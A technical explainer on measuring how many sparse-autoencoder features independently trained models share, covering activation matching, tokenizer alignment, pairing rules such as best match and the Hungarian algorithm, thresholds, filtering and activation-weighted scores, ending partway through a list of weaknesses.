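# Counting the features that independently trained models share: matching methods, baselines and confounds

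## What is compared when two models are said to share features

Two neural networks trained separately on the same task often perform about equally well, but they may not do so with the same internal parts. One way to check is to break each network's activations into features, then look for a counterpart in one network for each feature of the other. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to one recognisable pattern in the input, such as a date, French text or a picture of a train. When researchers say that two models share most of their features, they mean that they found counterparts for most of them. The result depends a good deal on how they extracted the features and how similar two features had to be to count as the same.

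### Activations and neurons

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers for each input, called the layer's activations, with one number per neuron. In a language model, each layer computes one list per token (a word or piece of a word). Stacking a layer's lists for many inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's representation at a given layer as this table. Each column records one neuron's activations across all the inputs, so the obvious way to compare two models would be to compare their columns.

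Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): a network can store more features than it has neurons if it gives them directions that overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because only a few features are active on any one input, so most of the possible interference never occurs.

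Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. But the transformer architecture behind most language models gives another reason not to expect one feature per neuron. Its layers read from and write to a shared running sum called the residual stream. No operation there singles out the individual neuron axes, so a feature may lie along any direction.

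### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE has learned from one model at one place in it. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a vector of feature activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

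$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ measures how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

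With so many features to draw on, rebuilding $x$ would be easy if they could all be active together, and the result would explain nothing. Something has to keep most of $z$ at zero. One method adds a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, the L1 penalty, to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features. The other common method, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

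As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has four features, each with a direction of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all offsets are zero. The activation vector is $x = (3.1, 3.9)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3.10 | 0 |
| Dates | (0, 1) | 3.90 | 0 |
| City names | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
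| Computer code | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic: the first responds to French text and city names, the second to dates, city names and code. The SAE activates only the city-name feature and reconstructs the activation vector (3.1, 3.9) as 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of 0.02. Combining French text at 3.1 with dates at 3.9 would have reconstructed it exactly, but with two active features instead of one. Interpreting the vector as a city name therefore depends partly on the activations and partly on the SAE's sparsity constraint.

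Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the best solution with this dictionary again uses only the city-name feature, but its activation shrinks to 4.48 because the penalty grows with activation. Gao and colleagues count this shrinkage among the drawbacks of L1. TopK avoids it and also sets the number of active features directly, which helps when comparing models. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) chose TopK so that they could use the same $k$ of 32 for 21 encoders whose activations are distributed differently.

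A dictionary can include dead features, which Gao and colleagues define as features that have not activated over 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE, which was trained with them. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore overstate how many features are available for matching.

### Why features need matching, and how to measure likeness

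An SAE leaves two records of each feature: its direction, and its activations over a set of inputs. Cosine similarity compares two directions $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Pearson correlation compares two series of activations $u$ and $v$, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, by whether they rise and fall on the same inputs:

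$$r(u, v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u - \mu_u)(v - \mu_v)]}{\sigma_u \sigma_v}$$

Cosine similarity between feature directions and correlation between feature activations both run from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity only makes sense if the two directions lie in the same space, as they do when both dictionaries come from one model. Two separately trained models may have layers of different widths, and even at equal width the fifth axis of one has no relation to the fifth axis of the other. Correlation requires only that both models process the same inputs, so it is the usual choice for comparing features across models.

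Feature 412 in one model need not correspond to feature 412 in another, because the order in which a dictionary lists its features is arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) explains this for ordinary neurons. Shuffling the units within a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, gives a network that computes the same thing. Similarly, reordering the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore have to search for each feature's counterpart. The source is the model whose features they look up, the target is the model in which they search, and the best match of a source feature is the most similar feature in the target.

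### What people hope to learn

The most practical question is whether findings about one model carry over to another. Interpretability researchers often spend months studying a single network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) argues that if networks converge on the same mechanisms, it might be possible to draw up something like a periodic table of them and consult it for each new model. If every network is different in its details, researchers should work on automated methods rather than study those details by hand. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models arrive at similar algorithms but possibly represent them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. Shared-feature counts bear mainly on the strong version, which Barez and colleagues judge less well supported.

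Researchers also compare features to learn how architecture or training data affects what a model represents. Wang and colleagues asked whether one family of language models represents something that another does not. Cornet and colleagues studied how training with text affects image encoders. They found a feature that encoders trained with captions share and encoders trained on images alone lack. It responds to horses, skis, bikes and jetskis, which look very different, but English speakers can talk about riding all of them.

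The most ambitious hope is that any good model would find the same natural set of features, fixed by the data or the task. Agreement between independent training runs would be evidence for this. However, an SAE can recover such a set only if the activations determine it, up to the order and scale of the features. Classical results on dictionary learning guarantee this when the feature directions are close to orthogonal, but Barez and colleagues think that condition probably fails in large language models. The toy vector above is a small example of the ambiguity, since either one feature or two could explain it. SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds also partly disagree, so a mismatch between the features found in two models may not reflect a difference between the models.

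### From matching neurons to matching dictionaries

Matching units across networks is older than SAEs. In 2016, Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best matches ranged from correlations near 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others did not. One-to-one matching, which uses each target unit only once, gave many units the same partner as before, but where the partner changed, the new match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may cover, say, human faces with six units and the other with five, which leaves the sixth unit without a partner even though both networks cover the same thing.

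*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a stricter test and found less similarity. It looked for sets of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other by linear combination to within a fixed tolerance, and found almost no single neurons or small groups that qualified.

Other researchers compared whole layers without matching their features. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reduces each layer to its main directions and then finds the combinations that correlate best. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. For two activation tables $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns, its linear form is $\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2 / (\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F)$,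 where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or reordering the neurons does not change it. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind. CKA was built to pair corresponding layers, and among ten image networks of identical design it did so correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% at best for SVCCA. But it gives one number for the whole layer, which doesn't show which features the models share or lack. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves, for linear codes, that this number depends both on what a network represents and on how it packs that into neurons. By the paper's formula, two networks that squeeze the same 5,000 features into 500 neurons each, in unrelated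 ways, would score about 0.09. In its simulations, pairs with only some features in common could outscore more heavily compressed pairs with identical features.

Gurnee and colleagues brought neuron matching to language models at scale. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in the training seed, and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. They averaged these four correlations and subtracted a baseline, which they got by repeating the search after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, a threshold for which they claim no special justification. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%), and in GPT2-small, 4.16% did. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one fires when the previous token contains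 a comma. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that the share of universal neurons rose during training from under 5% to nearly 6%.

These figures are low for models with the same architecture and training data. The models could have learned mostly different things, or neurons could equally have been the wrong unit to match. If each network spreads its features over its neurons in its own way, few neurons will correspond even when every feature does. SAEs offered a way to distinguish between these explanations, and they could also be applied to architectures that have no comparable neurons.

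Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text collection. Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Matching neurons directly gave almost no sign of similarity. When they matched SAE features instead, the best correlation for each Pythia feature averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart above 0.95. This is good evidence that the models share structure that matching neurons misses, though the average somewhat overstates the similarity. Each Pythia feature's best match was chosen from some 590,000 Mamba features, and the pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending.

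## Recording features on common inputs and matching them

Wang and colleagues ran the same text through Pythia and Mamba, recorded every feature's activations, and found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature. These correlations averaged 0.74. Other researchers follow the same outline but choose different inputs, layers, similarity measures and pairing rules. These choices can change the result severalfold, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

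### Inputs, units and layers

The first choice is which inputs to run through both models. Wang and colleagues used 1 million tokens of web text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens in its main comparisons. Cornet and colleagues used 118,287 captioned photographs from the COCO collection.

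The sample has to be large enough for rare features to fire. A feature active on one token in 10,000 fires about three times in 30,000 tokens, and its correlations depend almost entirely on those three tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which matched separately trained dictionaries, required both features of a pair to fire at least 10 times. A feature that never fires has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation is undefined. Researchers should report whether they dropped such features or counted them as unmatched.

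The kind of input matters too, though it is hard to say how much. Lan and colleagues got broadly similar results when they switched to another text collection. Cornet and colleagues saw larger changes. Their score is a weighted average of best-match correlations. Between the last layers of image encoders, it averaged 0.265 on COCO, 0.187 on images scraped from the web with their captions, and 0.377 on photographs of flowers. They attribute the higher score on flowers to less varied images. But they trained new SAEs on each collection, so the changes could come from the dictionaries as well as from the inputs.

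The next choice is what counts as one input. For two language models it is usually a token. Image encoders divide a picture into patches, and two encoders may use patches of different sizes. An image encoder and a text encoder have no pieces in common. Cornet and colleagues avoided the problem by using one activation vector per photograph or caption, taken from the position where the encoder summarises the whole input. They trained their SAEs on every token and patch, but matched features only on these summaries. This allows any pair of encoders to be compared. But a feature that responds to one corner of an image may barely affect the summary, so the score provides little information about local features.

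Researchers can also record features before or after the SAE discards the weak ones. Cornet and colleagues recorded them before the TopK step to avoid missing any. In the toy example with $k = 1$, the French-text feature would then be recorded with an activation of 3.10, although the SAE sets it to zero for the reconstruction. Ognev and colleagues recorded activations after TopK and kept the zeros when computing correlations, because a feature that fires in one model but not in the other is a real difference between the models. Leaving out the zeros can hide this difference. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 1,000 inputs but coincide on only 10, as expected by chance. If their activations happen to rise and fall together on those 10 inputs, the correlation is close to 1 over the 10 alone but close to 0 over all 1,000.

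Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. Wang and colleagues searched all 24 Mamba layers for a counterpart to each Pythia feature. The matches were mostly at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers tended to match one around layer 6 of Mamba. Researchers who compare only one layer per model should therefore pick layers at similar relative depths rather than layers with the same number. Lan and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported a score for each pair.

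Searching all layers tests whether a feature has a counterpart anywhere in the other model, while searching one layer tests whether it has one at that depth. The results can differ a lot. Between image encoders, Cornet and colleagues' average on COCO was 0.463 over all layers and 0.265 over the last layers alone. From image encoders to text encoders, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.204 over all layers and 0.213 over the last layers. They concluded that what image and text encoders share lies mostly in their last layers.

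### Aligning models that split text differently

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". After the first such difference, tokens at the same position in the two models no longer correspond, so a token-by-token comparison pairs activations from different words. Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues avoided this by comparing only models with the same tokenizer, which rules out most comparisons between families.

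Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved the problem by matching stretches of text instead of tokens. Their algorithm walks through both token sequences at once. If the next two tokens decode to the same text, it pairs them. If they don't, it adds a token to whichever side has the shorter text, and repeats this until both sides spell out the same thing. It then keeps the activation at the last token of each window and discards the others. For the text "In 1989 Berlin", it might work like this:

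| Text window | Model A's tokens | Model B's tokens | Positions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | In | 1 and 1 |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 | 2 and 3 |
| Berlin | Berlin | Ber, lin | 3 and 5 |

Without alignment, the third position would pair "Berlin" in model A with "9" in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken keep the last token because both models have processed the whole window by then. They hope that this token's activation captures the meaning of the window, though they do not test this separately. A feature that fires only on "198" would not be recorded.

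The method rarely fails on ordinary text. On 1,000 samples, it aligned 99.2% for Llama and Qwen models and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Ognev and colleagues extended it to four models, ignored differences in case and spacing, and capped windows at 16 tokens. Of 4 million windows, 93% contained one token in every model, and the aligned positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. So for most English text, the method changes little beyond keeping the models' tokens aligned.

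The failures are few, but they are concentrated in particular kinds of text. Most of Jiralerspong and Bricken's failures involved chat messages with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Ognev and colleagues had nine failures in about 11,500 chunks of text: seven on Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and two on 17-digit strings in document identifiers. Features for such text would have fewer inputs to match on. This hardly affects an average over a whole dictionary, but it could matter in a study of features for emoji or Khmer.

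*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It pairs each source token with the target token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end. With model B as the source, "198" and "9" would both be paired with model A's "1989". This keeps every source token, but it compares "198" with a position where model A has already read the final 9. The text-window method keeps only positions where both models have read the same text, so it is safer for correlations.

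### Correlation or cosine

Activation correlation can compare features from any two models, while cosine similarity needs both dictionaries to describe the same activation space. In practice, this limits cosine similarity to two SAEs trained at the same place in the same model. One can train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to convert the feature directions, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for a different test, but the similarity then depends on how good the map is.

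Where cosine is available, it needs no inputs, so rare features pose no special problem. It does require choosing between each feature's encoder direction, which determines which activations switch the feature on, and its decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. This choice can change the results considerably. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a blog post on SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, found consistently more matches with decoder directions than with encoder ones.

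In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) called a feature shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Where the two matchings disagreed, both cosines were usually low, so disagreement was a sign of a poor match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar rule and gives some theoretical support for it. Under its assumptions, which include that the true features are clearly distinct from one another, the probability that the encoder and decoder matchings agree approaches 1 as the training data grow.

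### Assigning counterparts

There are two common ways to pair features once every source feature has been compared with every target feature. Best match pairs each source feature with the most similar target feature, so several source features can share a counterpart. One-to-one matching uses each target feature at most once and maximizes the total similarity under that limit. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible arrangement.

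Suppose model A and model B have three features each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The same nine numbers give different scores depending on the rule:

| Rule | Pairs | Mean | At or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 |
| Best match from B | B1–A1, B2–A2, B3–A3 | 0.53 | 1 of 3 |
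| One-to-one | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 0.53 | 1 of 3 |

A1 and A2 both resemble B1, so best match from A pairs them both with it. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, although A2 and B2 have a correlation of only 0.3. The correlations in this arrangement total 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the best one-to-one arrangement that pairs A2 with B1. Best match from B produces the same pairs as one-to-one matching here because each B feature correlates most strongly with a different A feature, but the two methods can produce different pairs in other cases.

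Whether A2 should count as shared depends on the question. Best match suits the question of whether model B responds to the pattern that A2 detects, and B1 is good evidence that it does. To find out whether the two dictionaries contain the same list of features, one-to-one matching is more suitable, because A2 has no partner of its own.

Best match never scores lower than one-to-one matching from the same source, because it pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart. Ognev and colleagues therefore used it to score the matching of separate dictionaries when they compared that approach with their own method. This gave the rival approach a score at least as high as any one-to-one pairing could reach.

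Wang and colleagues named the best-match score the max pairwise Pearson correlation, or MPPC. For feature $i$ of source model $A$ and target model $B$, it is

$$\rho_i^{A \to B} = \max_j \; r(f_i^A, f_j^B)$$

where $f_i^A$ is the series of activations of feature $i$ over the common inputs and $r$ is Pearson correlation. The score for a whole model is the average over its $m$ features:

$$\text{MPPC}^{A \to B} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^{A \to B}$$

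The score depends on the direction of the comparison. In the example, $\text{MPPC}^{A \to B}$ is 0.70 and $\text{MPPC}^{B \to A}$ is 0.53. Wang and colleagues therefore reported both directions. Cornet and colleagues considered averaging the two but decided against it because the difference can be informative. SigLIP2's text encoder scored far lower as the source against image encoders than as the target, which they took to mean that it represents many things that image encoders lack.

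The direction of matching matters most when the dictionaries differ in size. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared a dictionary of 12,288 features with one of 3,072, both trained on the same model and the same text. About 26% of the large dictionary's features had a match in the small one, while 89% of the small dictionary's features had a match in the large one. These percentages correspond to about 3,140 and 2,740 features, so most of the gap between the percentages comes from dividing by different totals.

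Some of the matching was many-to-one. About 3,140 large-dictionary features found partners among at most 2,740 small-dictionary features, so at least 400 of them shared a partner with another. One-to-one matching could have covered at most 25% of the large dictionary, which has 12,288 features to the small one's 3,072. A one-to-one score therefore needs a stated denominator when dictionaries differ in size. Dividing by the size of the smaller dictionary gives the share of its features that have a match in the larger one, while dividing by the size of the larger one counts every surplus feature as unmatched.

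The two rules have given almost the same answer in comparisons between SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose preferred the Hungarian algorithm in principle, but found that it paired most features with their nearest neighbour anyway and that the shared fraction barely changed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used best match because it takes much less computation, and found that the matched features overlapped by 97.8% with those from one-to-one matching. With two different models and dictionaries of unequal size, more features may well have the same best match, and then it is worth running both rules.

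One variant, mutual best match, keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. In the example it keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3, which have a mean of 0.65. On real dictionaries it tends to give higher averages than plain best match, because it discards features without a clear partner. For two SAEs trained on the same model, Ognev and colleagues got a median correlation of 0.770 with best match and 0.871 with mutual best match.

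Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) built one-to-one pairs greedily in *Semantic Convergence*, repeatedly matching the most correlated pair of features still unmatched. This gives the same result as the Hungarian algorithm in the example, but it can do worse. Suppose A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The greedy method pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2, for a mean correlation of 0.50. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a mean of 0.80.

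Another option is to split a feature among several partners. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another. Each feature gets a share of its dictionary's total activation, and the method distributes those shares across the other dictionary without giving any feature there more than its own share. In the three-feature example, suppose B1 carries as much activation as A1 and A2 together, and B2 carries almost none. Then A1 and A2 can both go entirely to B1, and the mean is 0.70. If all six features carry equal shares, B1 has room for only one of A1 and A2, and the result is the one-to-one score of 0.53. This seems a sensible compromise when one dictionary uses two features to cover what the other covers with one, although it makes the score depend on activation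 strengths as well as similarity.

### Averages and shared fractions

After matching, each source feature has a score for its best match. Researchers either average these scores or report the fraction that pass a threshold, called the shared fraction. The same average can come from very different distributions. Suppose every feature in one model scores 0.5, while in another model half the features score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Both models average 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the shared fraction is zero for the first model and one half for the second, but at 0.4 it is one for the first and still one half for the second. Changing the threshold can therefore reverse the ranking of two models.

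A threshold is easiest to defend when the similarities form two separate groups. Paulo and Belrose found one group of features with close counterparts and another with poor ones, and the 0.7 threshold fell between the two. If the similarities are spread evenly, any cut-off is arbitrary, and small changes to it will change the shared fraction. At a correlation of 0.7, one feature's activation accounts for about half of the variance in the other's ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so the features are closely related but some way from identical. The safest practice is to show the whole distribution, or at least the shared fraction at several thresholds.

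Scores from different papers are hard to compare for similar reasons. Ognev and colleagues matched separately trained dictionaries from four language models of about a billion parameters and found a median best-match correlation of 0.45, while Wang and colleagues found a mean of 0.74. The lower score does not show that Ognev and colleagues' models share fewer features, because the studies differed in more than the statistic they reported. Wang and colleagues searched every layer, while Ognev and colleagues searched one layer per model. Wang and colleagues' two models also had the same tokenizer and training data, while the other four models came from different developers. Finally, Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Ognev and colleagues used TopK SAEs.

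### Computing the correlations

Matching needs the correlation of every source feature with every target feature, which can mean billions of pairs. Fortunately, all of them come out of one matrix multiplication. First, standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation of two standardised features is their dot product divided by the number of inputs $N$. If $\tilde F_A$ is the table of standardised activations for model $A$, with one row per input and one column per feature, and $\tilde F_B$ is the same for model $B$, then

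$$R = \frac{1}{N}\, \tilde F_A^{\mathsf T}\, \tilde F_B$$

contains every correlation. Best match from $A$ is the largest entry in each row of $R$, and best match from $B$ is the largest entry in each column.

The multiplication takes about $2 \, N \, n_A \, n_B$ arithmetic operations for dictionaries of $n_A$ and $n_B$ features. Cornet and colleagues give figures for their largest models, with 24 layers of 8,192 features each, on the 118,287 COCO images:

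| Layers compared | Operations | Time at the chip's peak speed | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 of each model | 9.14 × 10¹⁵ | 469 seconds | 609 seconds |
| Last of each model | 1.59 × 10¹³ | 0.81 seconds | 1.01 seconds |

The peak-speed figures are for a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Restricting the search to one layer per model cuts the work by a factor of 24 × 24, or 576. By the same formula, Wang and colleagues' comparison of about 295,000 Pythia features with 590,000 Mamba features over 1 million tokens needs around 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. That would take about five hours at the A100's peak speed.

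Memory is often the tighter limit. Storing all the correlations between Cornet and colleagues' 24-layer models would take about 155 gigabytes, more than an A100 holds. They suggest multiplying the tables in blocks. This works well for best match, because the program can discard each block after use, keeping only the highest correlation so far for each feature. The Hungarian algorithm needs the similarities together, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. It is practical for a pair of layers with tens of thousands of features each, but not for a search across all the layers of two models. Partly for this reason, large comparisons tend to use best match.

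### Filtering before scoring

Some researchers remove part of the dictionary before they compute a score, and Lan and colleagues filtered most heavily. After giving each feature its best match, they removed pairs whose strongest activations fell on padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation, which they call non-concept features. They also required the two features in a pair to share at least one of their top five tokens. Then they removed matches in which several features had the same partner, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. About 10% to 30% of the pairs remained in their main experiments.

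They wanted to test whether the matched features are arranged alike in the two models, so they applied SVCCA, the method for comparing whole layers, to the decoder directions of the paired features. Filtering raised the score considerably. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, it rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they removed only the features for full stops and padding. Removing features for seven other tokens chosen at random left it at 0.73, so having fewer pairs does not by itself explain the rise. Removing shared partners usually made less difference, but for one pair of layers in two Pythia models it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

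The effect on correlations is less uniform. When Son and colleagues applied a non-concept filter to two Gemma models of different sizes, the highest average correlation for any pair of layers rose from 0.70 to 0.74, but some of the surrounding averages fell by 0.10 to 0.15. Those averages probably fell because the filter removed punctuation features, which Wang and colleagues found often match almost perfectly.

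Filtering on correlation itself raises the average by construction. In the three-feature example, dropping matches below 0.5 removes A3. The mean correlation from A rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and the shared fraction at 0.7 rises from two of three to two of two, although the models have not changed. Requiring mutual best matches causes a milder form of the same problem.

Filtering is reasonable when the question is about the matched features, as it was for Lan and colleagues. Best match gives every feature a partner, even one with no real counterpart, and these forced pairs would add noise to a comparison of how the matched features are arranged. But when the question is how much the models share, the unmatched features have to stay in the denominator. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models, the pairs left after filtering had an average correlation of 0.66 but made up only 7%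 of the total.

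## Weighted scores and Comparative Sharedness

MPPC weights every source feature equally, whether it responds to ten images or ten thousand. In July 2025 Cornet and colleagues proposed a weighted version, wMPPC, in which more active features count for more. They also proposed Comparative Sharedness, which ranks individual features by how much better they match one model, or group of models, than another. They used the two scores to compare 21 encoders of images and text.

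### Weighting by total activation

The weight of a source feature is its activation added up over every input $x$ in the collection $D$:

$$S_i^A = \sum_{x \in D} f_i^A(x)$$

The weighted score is then the average of the best-match correlations with these weights:

$$\text{wMPPC}^{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_i S_i^A \, \rho_i^{A \to B}}{\sum_i S_i^A}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is just MPPC. In the earlier three-feature example, A1, A2 and A3 had best-match correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The weights can move their average a long way:

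| Weights of A1, A2 and A3 | wMPPC |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 8 | 0.49 |

The difference between the two scores has a simple form. A weighted average equals the plain average plus the covariance of weights and values, divided by the mean weight. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

$$\text{wMPPC} = \text{MPPC} + r_{S\rho} \cdot \frac{\sigma_S}{\mu_S} \cdot \sigma_\rho$$

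where $r_{S\rho}$ is the correlation across features between weight and best match, $\sigma_S/\mu_S$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and $\sigma_\rho$ is the standard deviation of the best-match correlations. Weighting raises the score if the more active features have better matches, and lowers it if they have worse ones.

Cornet and colleagues give two of these three numbers. For CLIP's image encoder, the standard deviation of the weights is 1.91 times their mean. For CLIP matched to SigLIP2, the correlation between weight and best match is 0.36. The product of these two numbers is about 0.69, so weighting raises the score by about 0.69 standard deviations of the best-match correlations. If that standard deviation were 0.15, for example, the increase would be about 0.10. That is a large difference when most of the scores lie between 0.1 and 0.6, so a wMPPC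 should not be compared with an unweighted figure such as the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of features in the average. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates this number by dividing the total number of features by one plus the square of $\sigma_S/\mu_S$. By that formula, CLIP's 8,192 features carry about as much information as 1,760 equally weighted ones.

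The formula uses only the source's weights, so a match counts the same whether the target feature is barely active or one of the target's main features.

### Whether active features are the important ones

The best argument for weighting is that rarely active features are often unreliable. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs of 4,096 features on the same SigLIP2 activations with different random seeds. After one-to-one matching, the average similarity between the dictionaries was only 0.16. But 512 features accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and their average similarity was 0.92. An unweighted average over such a dictionary would mostly measure how well the other 3,584 features match.

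Many of those rare features still had a clear meaning. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention one for yaks and one for Valentine's Day hearts, while typical high-activation features responded to "red" or "two women". A weighted score is steadier, but it provides little information about specialised knowledge, so it is a poor way to check, for example, whether two models share a rare and dangerous capability.

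In some language models, the most important SAE features are less likely than average to reappear when the SAE is trained with another seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed each one. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 features had a counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary. Gemma-2-9B showed the opposite pattern, with counterparts for 92% of the top 50 and 58% of the whole dictionary.

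They trace the problem to massive activations, a few very large values that make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly to the side, as long as their sideways components cancel. TopK does not push the SAE toward any one of these solutions, so different seeds produce different sets of features.

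Delisle and Tan use a measure of importance other than total activation, but their explanation suggests that total activation could go wrong in the same way. Features at an angle to the main direction need larger activations to reconstruct it. Two features on opposite sides of it, each at 60 degrees, need twice the total activation of a single aligned feature, so the unreliable solution also gets more weight. The effect may be smaller in Cornet and colleagues' scores, which use one summary vector per image or caption. But it is not limited to language models. Delisle and Tan found that 96.2% of the variance across image patches in the image encoder DINOv2-base lay along one direction.

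An easy check for this is to leave out the features that overlap with the main direction and see whether the wMPPC changes much. If it does, it depends too heavily on them. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine with the main direction was at least 0.01. This removed fewer than 4% of the features in each dictionary, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 had counterparts across seeds.

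Total activation has some other weaknesses as a weight:

- It depends on scale. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a feature's encoder output and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the feature's weight. Decoder directions should therefore have the same length before anyone compares weights.
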